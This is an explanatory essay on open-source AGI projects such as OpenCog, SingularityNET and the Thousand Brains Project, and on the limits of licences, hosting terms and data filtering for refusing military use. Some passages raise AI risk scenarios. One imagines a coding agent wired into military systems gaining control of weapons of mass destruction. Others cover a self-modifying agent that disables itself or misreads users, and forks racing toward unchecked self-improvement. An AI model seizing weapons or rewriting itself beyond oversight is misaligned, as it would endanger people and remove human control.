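# Open-source AGI projects and the refusal of military use

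## What open-source AGI means and how a developer can refuse military use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several projects that aim to build AGI publish their code or trained models for anyone to use. They range from small research efforts such as OpenCog to companies the size of Meta. Some of their developers have said they do not want armies to use their work, but publishing it makes military use hard to prevent because armies can get it too. What a developer can still refuse depends on what it releases, under what terms, and how it defines military use.

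### Definitions of AGI

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI and that many of the proposed definitions come from companies that sell the models. Some people think AGI has already been reached. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI, because Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers.

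OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Surveys of experts often define AGI by occupation instead, as a system that could do most human jobs as well as an ordinary worker.

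A third approach defines AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic measures. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. The paper divides this into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores now mainly show how the test works.

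Under any of these definitions, a qualifying system could do most of a staff officer's desk work. A developer can decline to build a missile guidance system, but a general system has no separate military part to leave out.

### Open source and open weights

A developer can publish the parts of a model separately. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs. Inference code runs the model using those weights, and training code produces them (*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023). The developer can also publish the training data, and others receive the published parts under a licence.

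The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. The licence may require changed versions to carry the same terms (copyleft), but it may not forbid any purpose, so a release that bans military use does not meet the definition. "Open weights" is a looser term for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The table draws on the definition and on a separate comparison by the Open Source Initiative.

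| Part | Open-source AI | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Yes | Usually |
| Training code | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes where possible; otherwise a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system | No, or a partial description |
| Licence | Any purpose | Varies, from almost no conditions to a list of forbidden uses |

Critics still dispute whether a description of the training data can replace the data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) therefore reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the data, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Most models called open source are in fact open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Meta, for instance, releases its Llama models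 with inference code but no training code, under a restrictive licence. Other developers use permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use as long as copyright notices stay in place.

Scientists care about the missing training data because they cannot reproduce the model without it. An army has less reason to care, because the weights and inference code are enough to run the model and train it further.

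### Dual use and the range of military use

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compare two meanings of "dual use" in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In export control, it means usable for both civilian and military purposes. The Manhattan Project, for example, led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb. In research ethics, it means usable for both benefit and serious harm, whoever causes the harm. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and defended the work as protection against future pandemics, but the same knowledge might help someone start one.

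Military use and serious harm do not always overlap. An army might use a language model only to schedule truck repairs, while a gang might use one to make poison. Companies' safety policies mostly address serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the risks covered by a dozen company frameworks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ordinary use by armed forces is not on the list, so a company could keep every promise in such a framework and still supply an army.

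Military use also covers a wide range of tasks, many of them office work. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that OpenAI expects military staff to use its ChatGPT to summarise policy documents, draft procurement papers and generate checklists. Microsoft (2025) stated that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with AI services, including language translation, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company evidently wanted to distance itself from targeting but not from translation, though a translated phone call can also become the reason for a strike.

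Military disclaimers are statements or rules by which developers refuse to build for armed forces, take their money or license work to them. Two such disclaimers may refuse quite different things. A rule against all military purposes excludes an army's translators, medics and mechanics, while a rule against weapons does not.

### Seven points of refusal

A developer can refuse at seven points, from the first announcement of a project to the decision whether to release anything.

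| Refusal | Whom it binds | Who could detect a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The developer, by its word | Staff, journalists | Criticism, resignations |
| Refusing military money | The developer or its institute | Staff, auditors, readers of funding acknowledgements | Returning the money, if internal rules demand it |
| Refusing partners | The developer; a partner only through a contract | Staff, readers of joint papers and announcements | Ending the collaboration |
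| Licence term | Those who accept the licence | Hardly anyone, unless the user publishes or somebody leaks | A lawsuit with an uncertain outcome |
| Terms of a hosted service | Account holders | The host, in part; outside investigators | Closing the account |
| Removing a capability before release | Nobody in law; every user in practice, until someone restores it | Anyone who tests a retrained copy | None after release |
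| Not releasing | Everyone outside the developer | The developer's security staff, if someone steals the weights | Prosecuting the thief, which does not bring back the copies |

A statement of intent, a funding rule and a choice of partners all govern the developer's own conduct, so the developer can keep them without anyone else's cooperation. A project without military funders also has no military deliverables to shape what it builds. But these commitments depend on the developer's will to keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. And none of these refusals binds downstream users, the people who run or adapt the released code or weights.

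Developers can use licence terms to try to restrict what users do with a model. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1% carried restrictions on use and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. The researchers also ran a tool that let developers compose their own restrictions, and found that clauses about warfare were among the less popular choices. They call the means of tracking compliance "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a program contains a licensed component, but is much worse at detecting how the component is used.

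A developer that detects military use may still be unable to enforce its terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that a licence depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and that weights probably have none because they may be purely functional. A contract could exist without copyright, but it would bind only those who deal with the developer, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to any terms. By the end of 2024, no model developer had gone further than suspending accounts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also concludes that developers can often do little to enforce such terms.

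A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can cut off a customer's access. Microsoft did this in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using the company's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. An earlier Microsoft review had found no breach of its terms. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told employees that a new review supported parts of the report and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services. Microsoft could cut off the services quickly once it chose to, but it learned of the use from journalists. Their sources had information that Microsoft could not get, because it does not read its customers' content in such an investigation. The term it enforced prohibited mass surveillance, which is much narrower than military use,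 and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

A developer can also remove a capability, which needs no agreement from the user, by filtering certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, at some risk to useful abilities. It seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer worried about biological weapons can therefore cut out much of virology, but filtering is poorly suited to refusing military use because civilian users also want planning, translation and logistics.

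A developer that releases nothing avoids most of these problems but must guard the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A developer that keeps its model private may still sell armies access to it, in which case the terms of service determine which military uses are allowed.

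### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are files of numbers. A copy works exactly as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has stored the files can keep using them or upload them again. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for all users at once, but a developer who has published the weights can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it.

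In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

### An army laboratory on an isolated network

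Suppose an army laboratory downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a network with no outside connection. The developer opposes military use and bans it in the licence, takes no military money, and has no military partners.

A company has already adapted an open model for military use, though no ban stood in its way. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, EdgeRunner AI, took gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI had published under the Apache 2.0 licence, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites for use on offline devices. They then compared it with GPT-5, one of the leading hosted models at the time, on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The company made the tests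 and keeps them private, and two of the four sets had fewer than 200 questions, too few to reveal modest differences. The stronger evidence is that the project needed only a download from OpenAI and the permission already given in the licence. American forces and defence contractors are interested in such models because they can run them securely offline, according to a WIRED article that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises in *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

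The developer's statement, though sincere, has no effect on the imagined laboratory. The laboratory also doesn't break the rule against military money, because it paid nothing. The refusal of partners deprives the army of some expert help, but EdgeRunner's engineers managed without it. Terms for a hosted service do not apply because there is no host. Microsoft acknowledges that it likewise cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

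The licence still formally applies if the laboratory accepted it, but to enforce it the developer would first have to learn of the breach, most likely through a leak or a published paper. If the army is American, *27.201-1 General*, a section of the US procurement rules, limits the remedy for copyright infringement by or for the government to a suit for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The developer cannot get an injunction or directly sue a contractor that infringed with the government's consent. The underlying statute, as GovInfo publishes it, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so a complaint about a foreign army would need some other legal basis.

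Removing a capability is the only form of refusal that stays with the model when a military laboratory copies its files. If the developer left a field of knowledge out of the training data, the model lacks that knowledge even on the laboratory's isolated network. The laboratory can try to restore it using the army's own manuals and specialists, with no one monitoring the work. Withholding the weights would have kept the model out of the laboratory unless someone stole them, but the developer has already released them and can now withhold only those of its next model.

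## OpenCog and SingularityNET: relying on openness instead of prohibition

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, has worked on AGI since the 1990s. He leads OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and SingularityNET, a network that aims to run AI on many people's computers without a central owner. He has warned against leaving AGI to armies and a few powerful governments. He tries to prevent this by giving everyone access to the technology, which means armies get it too. Between 2003 and 2014 he also worked on contracts for American military and intelligence agencies.

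### OpenCog, Hyperon and SingularityNET

OpenCog began as a commercial product. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel said that his company Novamente started writing the code in about 2001 and kept it proprietary. In 2008 he and several colleagues cleaned it up and published it.

OpenCog is built around a store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. A node can stand for a concept and a link for a relation between concepts. Links can also join more than two nodes or point to other links, so the network can represent a statement about another statement, or a whole program. Separate AI programs read and change this network. For example, when a logic program finds the links "A implies B" and "B implies C", it adds "A implies C" and estimates how likely that is. Another program, which works more like a neural network, records how strongly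 attention to A should lead to attention to C. A strong connection can prompt the logic program to check whether A and C are logically related. Goertzel theorises that general intelligence needs many methods that help one another in this way when one gets stuck.

OpenCog has not yet produced an AGI. In 2020 Goertzel described it as an early-stage research system, although his consulting business had already used it inside proprietary products for language processing, robot control and financial analysis. He was starting to rewrite it from scratch, partly so that one AtomSpace could spread over 10,000 machines instead of dozens. The rewrite became Hyperon. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that Hyperon's infrastructure "now basically works" and that his team was moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He expected human-level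 AGI in about 2029.

SingularityNET, which Goertzel helped found in 2017, is a separate project with its own code. VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* describes it as a sort of "GitHub for AI", after the website where programmers share code. It uses a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so people can offer AI services without a central company. An OpenCog system can use SingularityNET to run across many machines. SingularityNET later joined other blockchain projects in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

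### What the licences and the network permit

OpenCog's code is released under the GNU Affero General Public License, a copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a changed version, or lets others use it over a network, must offer those users the source code. The licence does not restrict what the software is used for. An army can adapt OpenCog for its own staff without publishing its changes. Goertzel also publishes Hyperon as open source, which likewise rules out a ban on military use.

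SingularityNET also gives up the power that hosting companies have to cut off military users. Microsoft was able to disable services for an Israeli military unit because it ran the computers. Goertzel wants AGI to run on a global network "without any central owner or controller". Nobody could cut off an army from the whole of such a network, though the owner of a single machine could still refuse to run military work on that machine.

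Goertzel told Shapira about OpenBGI (open beneficial general intelligence), a new venture that will build on Hyperon and use SingularityNET's infrastructure. It will consist of a company and a non-profit, and he wants the agreements between them to stop the company from squashing the non-profit once they have built AGI. Those agreements would protect the venture's purpose from the profit motive, but they would not by themselves stop either organisation from taking a defence contract. He mentioned no rule about military customers when he described the arrangement.

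### Nine proposals for a friendlier AGI

Goertzel's fullest treatment of safety in an open project is a paper with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, use "Friendly" for an AGI that acts for the benefit of humans. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this in a system far more intelligent than its makers, so they look for ways to improve the odds:

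1. Design the AGI so that it can learn ethics through every kind of memory, including habits and past experiences as well as stated rules.
2. Teach it ethics through interaction with people, at a level that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it stable goals in a hierarchy, with a few at the top from which it derives the rest.
4. Keep its early rounds of self-improvement slow and involve people closely in them.
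5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", meaning the internet and the people who use it.
6. Build online tools that help people with opposed views agree on values for it.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.
8. Develop the software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Start serious work early, while slower computers still leave time for ethical theory to keep up.

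These proposals concern how developers build, teach and pace an AGI, not who may run it. Anyone who copies the code can leave out most of them and replace the top-level goals in the third. Goertzel and Pitt describe a similar case, in which one team uses OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", a system that polices the world and holds back more dangerous AGI until people understand it better. A rival team takes a fork, a separately developed copy of the same code, and uses it to build an AGI that improves itself as fast as it can.

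The two authors consider government prohibition of AGI unrealistic. They argue that if some countries banned it, others would carry on for the economic benefits. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but they would struggle to detect an AGI project. Regulators would also have to distinguish early AGI from ordinary AI, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for this. A ban that countries widely ignored might move the work to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics. These arguments concern a state ban on AGI research, which is far broader than a licence term against military use. But a licence term would also be hard to enforce because violations are hard to detect, and a private developer has no inspectors.

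### The case for open development in 2012

Goertzel and Pitt present their preference for openness as an intuition and say they will not argue for it rigorously. Their first reason is a political distrust of small groups who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". An open project can draw on the knowledge of many more people.

They also expect open projects to contain fewer mistakes. They cite a saying from open-source software, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and add that outside theorists can find flaws in a design only if they can see it. This seems plausible for errors that everyone wants to fix, but it is less relevant to deliberate misuse, because a general can misuse the system without exploiting a bug.

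Their remaining argument is that secrecy protects less than it seems to. Someone may take over the leadership of a secret project, an outside power may seize it by force, or a member may defect for money or influence. This is probably their best argument about armies, since few organisations are better able than a state to take a project by force. It shows that a closed project might fail to keep its work from an army, but an open project does not try to.

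They weigh all this against the danger that "terrorist groups or other malevolent agents" will fork an open project and build something destructive. They reply that the public can already learn about many dangerous technologies and that terrorists make little use of this knowledge. They suggest the reason is social, in that people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admit that nobody can measure how much safety this provides, and they conclude that neither open nor closed development is a panacea. The Singularity Institute for AI, a research organisation that studies the risks of AGI, co-founded OpenCog but by 2012 had come to prefer closed development.

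The paper mentions armed forces only in passing, and never among the malevolent agents. Goertzel and Pitt cite a book on rules for lethal military robots, whose title they call chilling. Arguing against a ban, they say the US military would never give up its AI planning and scheduling software. They add that most military AI does "relatively harmless-sounding" work such as logistics and that killer robots are not its main use.

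The reply about terrorists does not apply to armies. It assumes that terrorists lack the necessary skill, but armies employ engineers or hire contractors who have it. Novamente, where both authors worked, was one of those contractors at the time.

### Goertzel's military and intelligence contracts

*Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) describes this work in detail. The table includes DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, and IARPA, a research agency that serves the intelligence agencies.

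| Years | Customer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | US Army intelligence, through Object Sciences Corporation | Software for searching and entering information in ordinary language |
| 2005–06 | National Security Agency, through a Virginia Tech laboratory | Evaluating language software; tools to search text and pick out names and other entities |
| 2008 | US Air Force | AI agents that play games with people from different cultures, to study their behaviour |
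| 2008 | IARPA | Detecting patterns in large, mixed stores of knowledge |
| 2010–11 | IARPA, as a consultant to a Dartmouth College group | Metalearning, or software that learns how to learn |
| 2010–14 | IARPA, through Lockheed Martin | Icarus, a simulation of how the brain makes sense of information |
| 2011–12 | DARPA, through Poulin Holdings | Machine learning to predict suicidal behaviour among military personnel |

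Five of these contracts began in the year of OpenCog's release or later, and two were running when the "Nine Ways" paper appeared in February 2012. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), a short company profile, also lists the defence contractors Northrop Grumman and CACI among Novamente's past and current clients. Goertzel has not hidden any of this. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Ben Goertzel*, includes national security among the fields in which he has decades of experience.

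The purposes varied a good deal. A model that identifies soldiers at risk of suicide might save lives, and few opponents of war would object to it. Icarus was closer to military operations. Goertzel described IARPA work on the Lex Fridman Podcast, evidently the same project, in which his group simulated seven parts of the brain to reproduce what happens in an intelligence analyst's mind "while they're trying to find terrorists on a map".

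Goertzel does not name OpenCog in any of the military or intelligence entries in his list of grants. Where he does name it, the money came from a Hong Kong government technology fund, which paid for six or seven programmers at a time between 2010 and 2016 to work on video games, toy robots and virtual characters. He states that most of his work since 2001 had commercial funding. The contracts therefore do not show that an army paid for OpenCog, but they do show that its leader accepted military money and military partners, and that he knew from experience how defence customers use AI research.

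He also criticized those customers. In the 2020 interview he contrasted New Zealand, where a government grant had paid for software to predict the fertility cycles of cows, with the United States, where he said AI grants were all "about how to kill people or spy on people". By his own list, that was an exaggeration. He also said that in Washington, once a project starts to work really well, "it's taken black", meaning that the government makes it secret. If so, an agency can take ideas from an open project and return nothing.

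### The 2021 revision: open code and closed systems

Goertzel (2021) qualifies his case for openness in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. He says that he and Pitt had found in their earlier paper that the benefits of open development outweigh the risks, although they had offered this only as an intuition. He adds that it has since become clearer that open code is not enough.

His reason is that modern AI gets its abilities from code combined with large amounts of data. He expects AGI to learn from experience, which will make its code an even smaller part of the whole. Two organisations could start with identical copies of Hyperon and, after a year of different experience, have quite different systems. If one of them keeps its data and running system secret, outsiders can read all the original code and still not know what that system has learned or what it does. To paraphrase him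 loosely, open code then gives not much protection against central control and exploitation.

Goertzel also writes in the paper that a sufficiently advanced AGI could become more ethical than people, but only if it can experiment and reflect on its own principles. He fears that the first AGIs will instead grow out of systems that pursue the goals of their "military or corporate creators" without question. He describes the main interests of the best-funded AI teams as "selling, killing, spying and gambling".

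Goertzel proposes SingularityNET as the solution. He wants a distributed AtomSpace, in which different people own different parts of one knowledge network. Search tools would cover all the parts, and a common description language would let AI programs from different developers connect to one another without human help. No single owner could then control the data or the running system. Goertzel calls it a hypothesis that such a network would produce more ethical AGI, and acknowledges that the network would be harder to build than an ordinary open-source release.

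The revision has the opposite implication for military use. An army that downloads Hyperon, trains it on classified data and runs it on an isolated network has the kind of closed system that worries him. The distributed network gives other people an alternative to such a system but does not prevent anyone from building one.

### Faulty code, weapons and an arms race

By 2026 Goertzel was speaking about military dangers more concretely. When Shapira asked him whether a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, he answered that a much weaker one might. He imagined someone connecting the next version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to the US military's systems, and the tool somehow gaining control of weapons of mass destruction. He said this would require only "buggy code connected to the world's most powerful weapon systems". He left open whether it would kill all humans or a large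 part of the population.

This warning concerns an army's decision to connect unreliable software to weapons, and does not depend on any theory about what a superintelligence would want. Open-source software can be unreliable too. Goertzel's team has published an experimental agent, OmegaClaw, that can rewrite its own code. He said that it sometimes disables itself this way, and sometimes misunderstands its user and does the wrong thing. His developers therefore changed it to test each modification on a clone of itself first. He considers these agents too weak to be dangerous unless people do dumb things with them. But downstream users do not have to keep the clone test, and the developers would not necessarily know if an army removed it.

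Goertzel is most worried about the period after the first human-level AGI and before superintelligence, which he thinks might last six to twelve months. During that time people will still be able to use AGI for their own ends. He described a "Trump AI" and a "Xi Jinping AI", each under pressure to improve itself faster than the other. He would like an AGI to upgrade itself cautiously, as a person would if they could operate on their own brain, but in an arms race that caution would be a disadvantage.

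### Who gains most from wide access

Shapira raised the main objection by asking Goertzel why a balance should result if many independent groups all have extremely powerful AI. Goertzel's argument needs an answer to this, and so does the Thousand Brains Project's similar case for its own release. Even if everyone receives the same code, armies already have more computers, private data and weapons to use with it.

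A simple calculation shows what openness can and cannot do. Suppose a user's power equals the quality of its code multiplied by its other resources. An army has 100 units of resources and a civilian group has 1. Both start with code of quality 1, so the army is 100 times as powerful. Then somebody writes code of quality 2.

| Who gets the new code | Army's power | Civilian group's power | Army's advantage |
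|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 2 | 100 to 1 |
| The army alone | 200 | 1 | 200 to 1 |
| The civilian group alone | 100 | 2 | 50 to 1 |

Open release leaves the army's relative advantage unchanged, while the absolute gap doubles from 99 to 198. That is better for civilians than a military monopoly and worse than a civilian one. The numbers are invented, and real resources do not multiply so neatly. The civilian group would do better than the table shows if extra computers bring diminishing gains, and worse if secret data make the new code more valuable to the army. Goertzel's own point about data in 2021 suggests that the second could happen.

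In his reply to Shapira, he compares the first two rows. He sees two realistic options for the dangerous period. Either groups in every country pursue their own aims with human-level AGI, or Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each control an AGI for geopolitical ends. He prefers the first. He said that a democratic world government managing AGI for everyone's good would be a pleasant idea, but that geopolitics is not moving in that direction. If powerful states will build AGI whatever other developers do, withholding OpenCog would deprive everyone else of it without disarming those states.

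He also hopes to increase the resources on the civilian side. He does not expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, but he wants to build a community of volunteers like the one behind Linux and to pool the processors in people's phones and laptops. In the table's terms, this would turn many groups with 1 unit each into a network with far more. The plan is reasonable for competing with companies, though he also said that his projects need much more computing power than they have. It is less suited to competing with an army, which can use the volunteers' improvements as well as its own.

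The third row is harder for him. Goertzel told Shapira that he thinks he can reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government. If he is right, his team will for a time have AGI when no army does, and publishing it would give it to every army at the start of the period he fears most. He would probably answer, as the 2012 paper does, that a small group cannot trust itself with such power or keep it safe from theft and force. That is a serious reason not to keep AGI secret indefinitely, but a weaker reason to publish it at once, because even an imperfectly kept secret might hold for the six to twelve months he expects the dangerous period to last.

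After that period he expects the problem to ease. He thinks that many superintelligent systems would form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because they could exchange thoughts directly and would solve more problems by cooperating than by fighting. When Shapira asked whether this would still work if the systems were selfish, he conceded that a mindplex could be malevolent too. He therefore relies on developers to give the first AGIs compassionate goals. He says he has a mathematical argument that such goals would probably survive self-modification in a system well above human level, but he has been unable to prove the same for one barely as intelligent as a person. Nor has he convinced himself that an AGI with bad starting goals would later acquire good ones, which matters here because an army with its own copy of the code would choose the starting goals itself.

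## The Thousand Brains Project: an unrestricted release and its critics

The Thousand Brains Project is a non-profit research group that tries to build intelligent machines based on the principles of the human neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for thought, speech and deliberate action. It publishes its code for anyone to use for any purpose. In January 2026, members of its online forum debated whether this was wise, and one raised the prospect of armed drones.

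The project began at Numenta, the company of Jeff Hawkins, who co-invented the PalmPilot handheld computer. *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (Quach, 2024) reports that the foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million to turn Hawkins's theory of the brain into software. Hawkins said the foundation expected that AI that learns through senses and movement would help with global health. Numenta released the code in November 2024 and then moved the project into an independent non-profit, which Viviane Clay directs. Hawkins sits on the boards of both organisations.

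### How Monty recognises an object

Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory starts from the cortical column, a small unit that repeats hundreds of thousands of times across the neocortex. According to the theory, each column learns models of whole objects by itself. It receives information from only a small patch of skin or retina, but it tracks where that patch is on the object as the body moves.

Monty is the first software based on this theory, and its "learning modules" take the place of columns. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay et al., 2025) describes how it works. A sensor examines a small patch of an object's surface and passes on the patch's position, orientation and features such as colour. The learning module stores these points in a three-dimensional map of the object. To recognise an object later, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, each combining a possible object, its possible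 orientation and the sensor's possible location on it.

When the sensor moves, the module shifts the spot in every hypothesis by the same distance, in the direction that fits the object's supposed orientation. For example, when the sensor rises 3 cm, the spot moves 3 cm towards the rim of a mug assumed to be upright, but 3 cm across the body of one assumed to be on its side. The module then compares the sensor's reading with the map at the new spot and adds or subtracts evidence. A wrong surface angle counts against a hypothesis but a wrong colour does not, so Monty relies mainly on shape. Several modules with separate sensors can also reach an answer in fewer movements by pooling their hypotheses, which the team calls voting.

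The researchers trained Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, showing it each one from 14 angles, and then made the test harder.

| Test condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% |
| Same orientations, with sensor noise | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% |
| New orientations, noise, and every object coloured blue | 73.1% |

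After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about half of them, compared with 1.3% for random guessing. It also learned the 77 objects one after another without forgetting much, while a standard image-recognition network forgot the earlier ones. That network needed pre-training on 14 million pictures to match Monty's accuracy from few examples. Including pre-training, the network used about 528 million times as many calculations as Monty to learn. This ratio overstates Monty's advantage, because developers can pre-train a network once and reuse it for many tasks. Even so, a system that learns new objects on the spot with little computing power would suit a drone that has lost its connection to base.

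Monty is an early research platform, still far from general intelligence. In these tests it examined single, motionless objects. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet dealt with objects that move and behave in complex ways, objects composed of other objects, or actions that change the outside world. In *2026/04* (2026), a quarterly review from the Thousand Brains Project, Clay reported improvements in modelling composed objects and a working prototype of a link to the physics simulator MuJoCo.

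The Thousand Brains Project's long-term aim is still AGI, and its *About the project* page describes a reverse-engineered neocortex as a "blueprint for building artificial general intelligence". A forum member wrote that Hawkins accepts a definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. This definition favours Monty's approach because it is about learning, not breadth of knowledge. Monty can store new long-term memories, which GPT-5 could not do in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it remembers only the shapes and surfaces of things.

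### The MIT licence and the patent pledge

The project publishes its source code and training data. It also publishes recordings of its research meetings, often long before Monty can do what the researchers discuss. Clay counted 162 videos in the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026), a review of the previous year. The code has a permissive MIT licence, and Numenta told members of its older forum that they could "fork the code and do whatever you like with it". A defence contractor could even sell an army a modified Monty without providing the source code, which OpenCog's copyleft licence would require.

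Numenta also holds patents, which the MIT licence does not mention. Copyright protects code as written, but a patent protects the method, so a patent owner can sue someone who uses the method in entirely new code. Numenta therefore made a separate public promise about its patents, which appears in the Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained*.

Numenta promises not to enforce the listed patents against anyone, as long as the user and its affiliates do not assert patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees, or profit from such claims. If a user sues any of them for patent infringement, Numenta may use its own patents in response, such as in a counterclaim. The other two clauses disclaim any warranty and place the pledge under California law.

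The pledge therefore withholds protection from anyone who attacks the project or its users with patents, whatever their product is for. A missile manufacturer could put Monty in a guidance system and stay protected as long as it made no patent claims against Numenta or its licensees.

Numenta could have added other conditions. ARIA, a British research funding agency, requires researchers who use patents under its climate pledge to obey all laws and to share certain resulting patents on the same terms. A condition against weapons would have had one advantage over a licence term, because a patent binds even people who never accepted any terms. But patents expire, and they apply only in the countries that granted them. When the US government uses an invention, American law also limits the patent holder to a claim for damages, as it does a copyright holder, so Numenta might have obtained money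 from the US Army but could not have stopped it from using the invention.

### Clay's reasons for releasing everything

Clay explained the team's decision in the January 2026 forum discussion *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. She was replying to a new member, "ash", who had objected to the project's long-term goals.

She mainly argues that a technology as powerful as the team expects Monty to become will not stay under the control of one well-meaning organisation. People who want to do harm will find a way, she wrote, and trying to keep the technology from them is a "hopeless battle". The brain already provides a blueprint, so somebody will build such a machine. The team would rather let everyone study the technology, find its faults and develop defences. She also doubts that a few owners would misuse it less than many would, which resembles Goertzel's argument for openness.

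The strength of the defence argument depends on the threat. Someone who knows the code might find a pattern of paint that makes Monty mistake a lorry for a shed, but the trick may fail if an army has retrained its copy on secret data. People under attack from a drone would also find radar and interceptors more useful than source code. Clay also points out that safeguards are easier to add because people can easily see how Monty reaches a conclusion. That same transparency would make the system easier for an army to test and trust.

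Her argument for publishing the research meetings is stronger. Publishing them gives safety researchers and policymakers time to prepare before the system can do much. The project could keep publishing the meetings even if it one day stopped releasing code, although a skilled team could build on the ideas alone.

Clay said the patent pledge helps prevent one company from taking control of the technology, but she acknowledged that this "doesn't address the human application of this technology for good or evil".

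### Robot factories and armed drones

Ash accepted that the team meant well but had heard the same reasoning many times before. Ash said developers had released face recognition, image generators and language models with similar hopes, but the best-resourced organisations became the main adopters of some of these tools, criminals used others for deepfakes and scams, and illustrators lost work to image generators. Ash gave no figures and left out the benefits, but the examples do show that a free download does not guarantee an equal share of the gains.

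Robotics could make the inequality worse. Anyone can rent even the most expensive server for a couple of hundred dollars an hour, ash wrote, but the public cannot access production lines and supply chains. Clay, who had stressed that Monty needs little data or computing power, conceded that many future applications will need robot hardware that not everyone can get.

Another member suggested training a system in a robot body and then moving it to a simpler device that ordinary people could afford. That might work for a conversational assistant, but it would not help a village that needed machines to rebuild a bridge. An army already has factories, vehicles and aircraft in which to install the software. Hobby drones are a partial exception because many people can afford one, but their low price also lets small armed groups benefit from better software.

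The same member hoped that Monty would become "the Linux of AI", after the free operating system that anyone can run. Ash replied that one cannot tell Linux to "build me a swarm of armed drones" and expect to get one.

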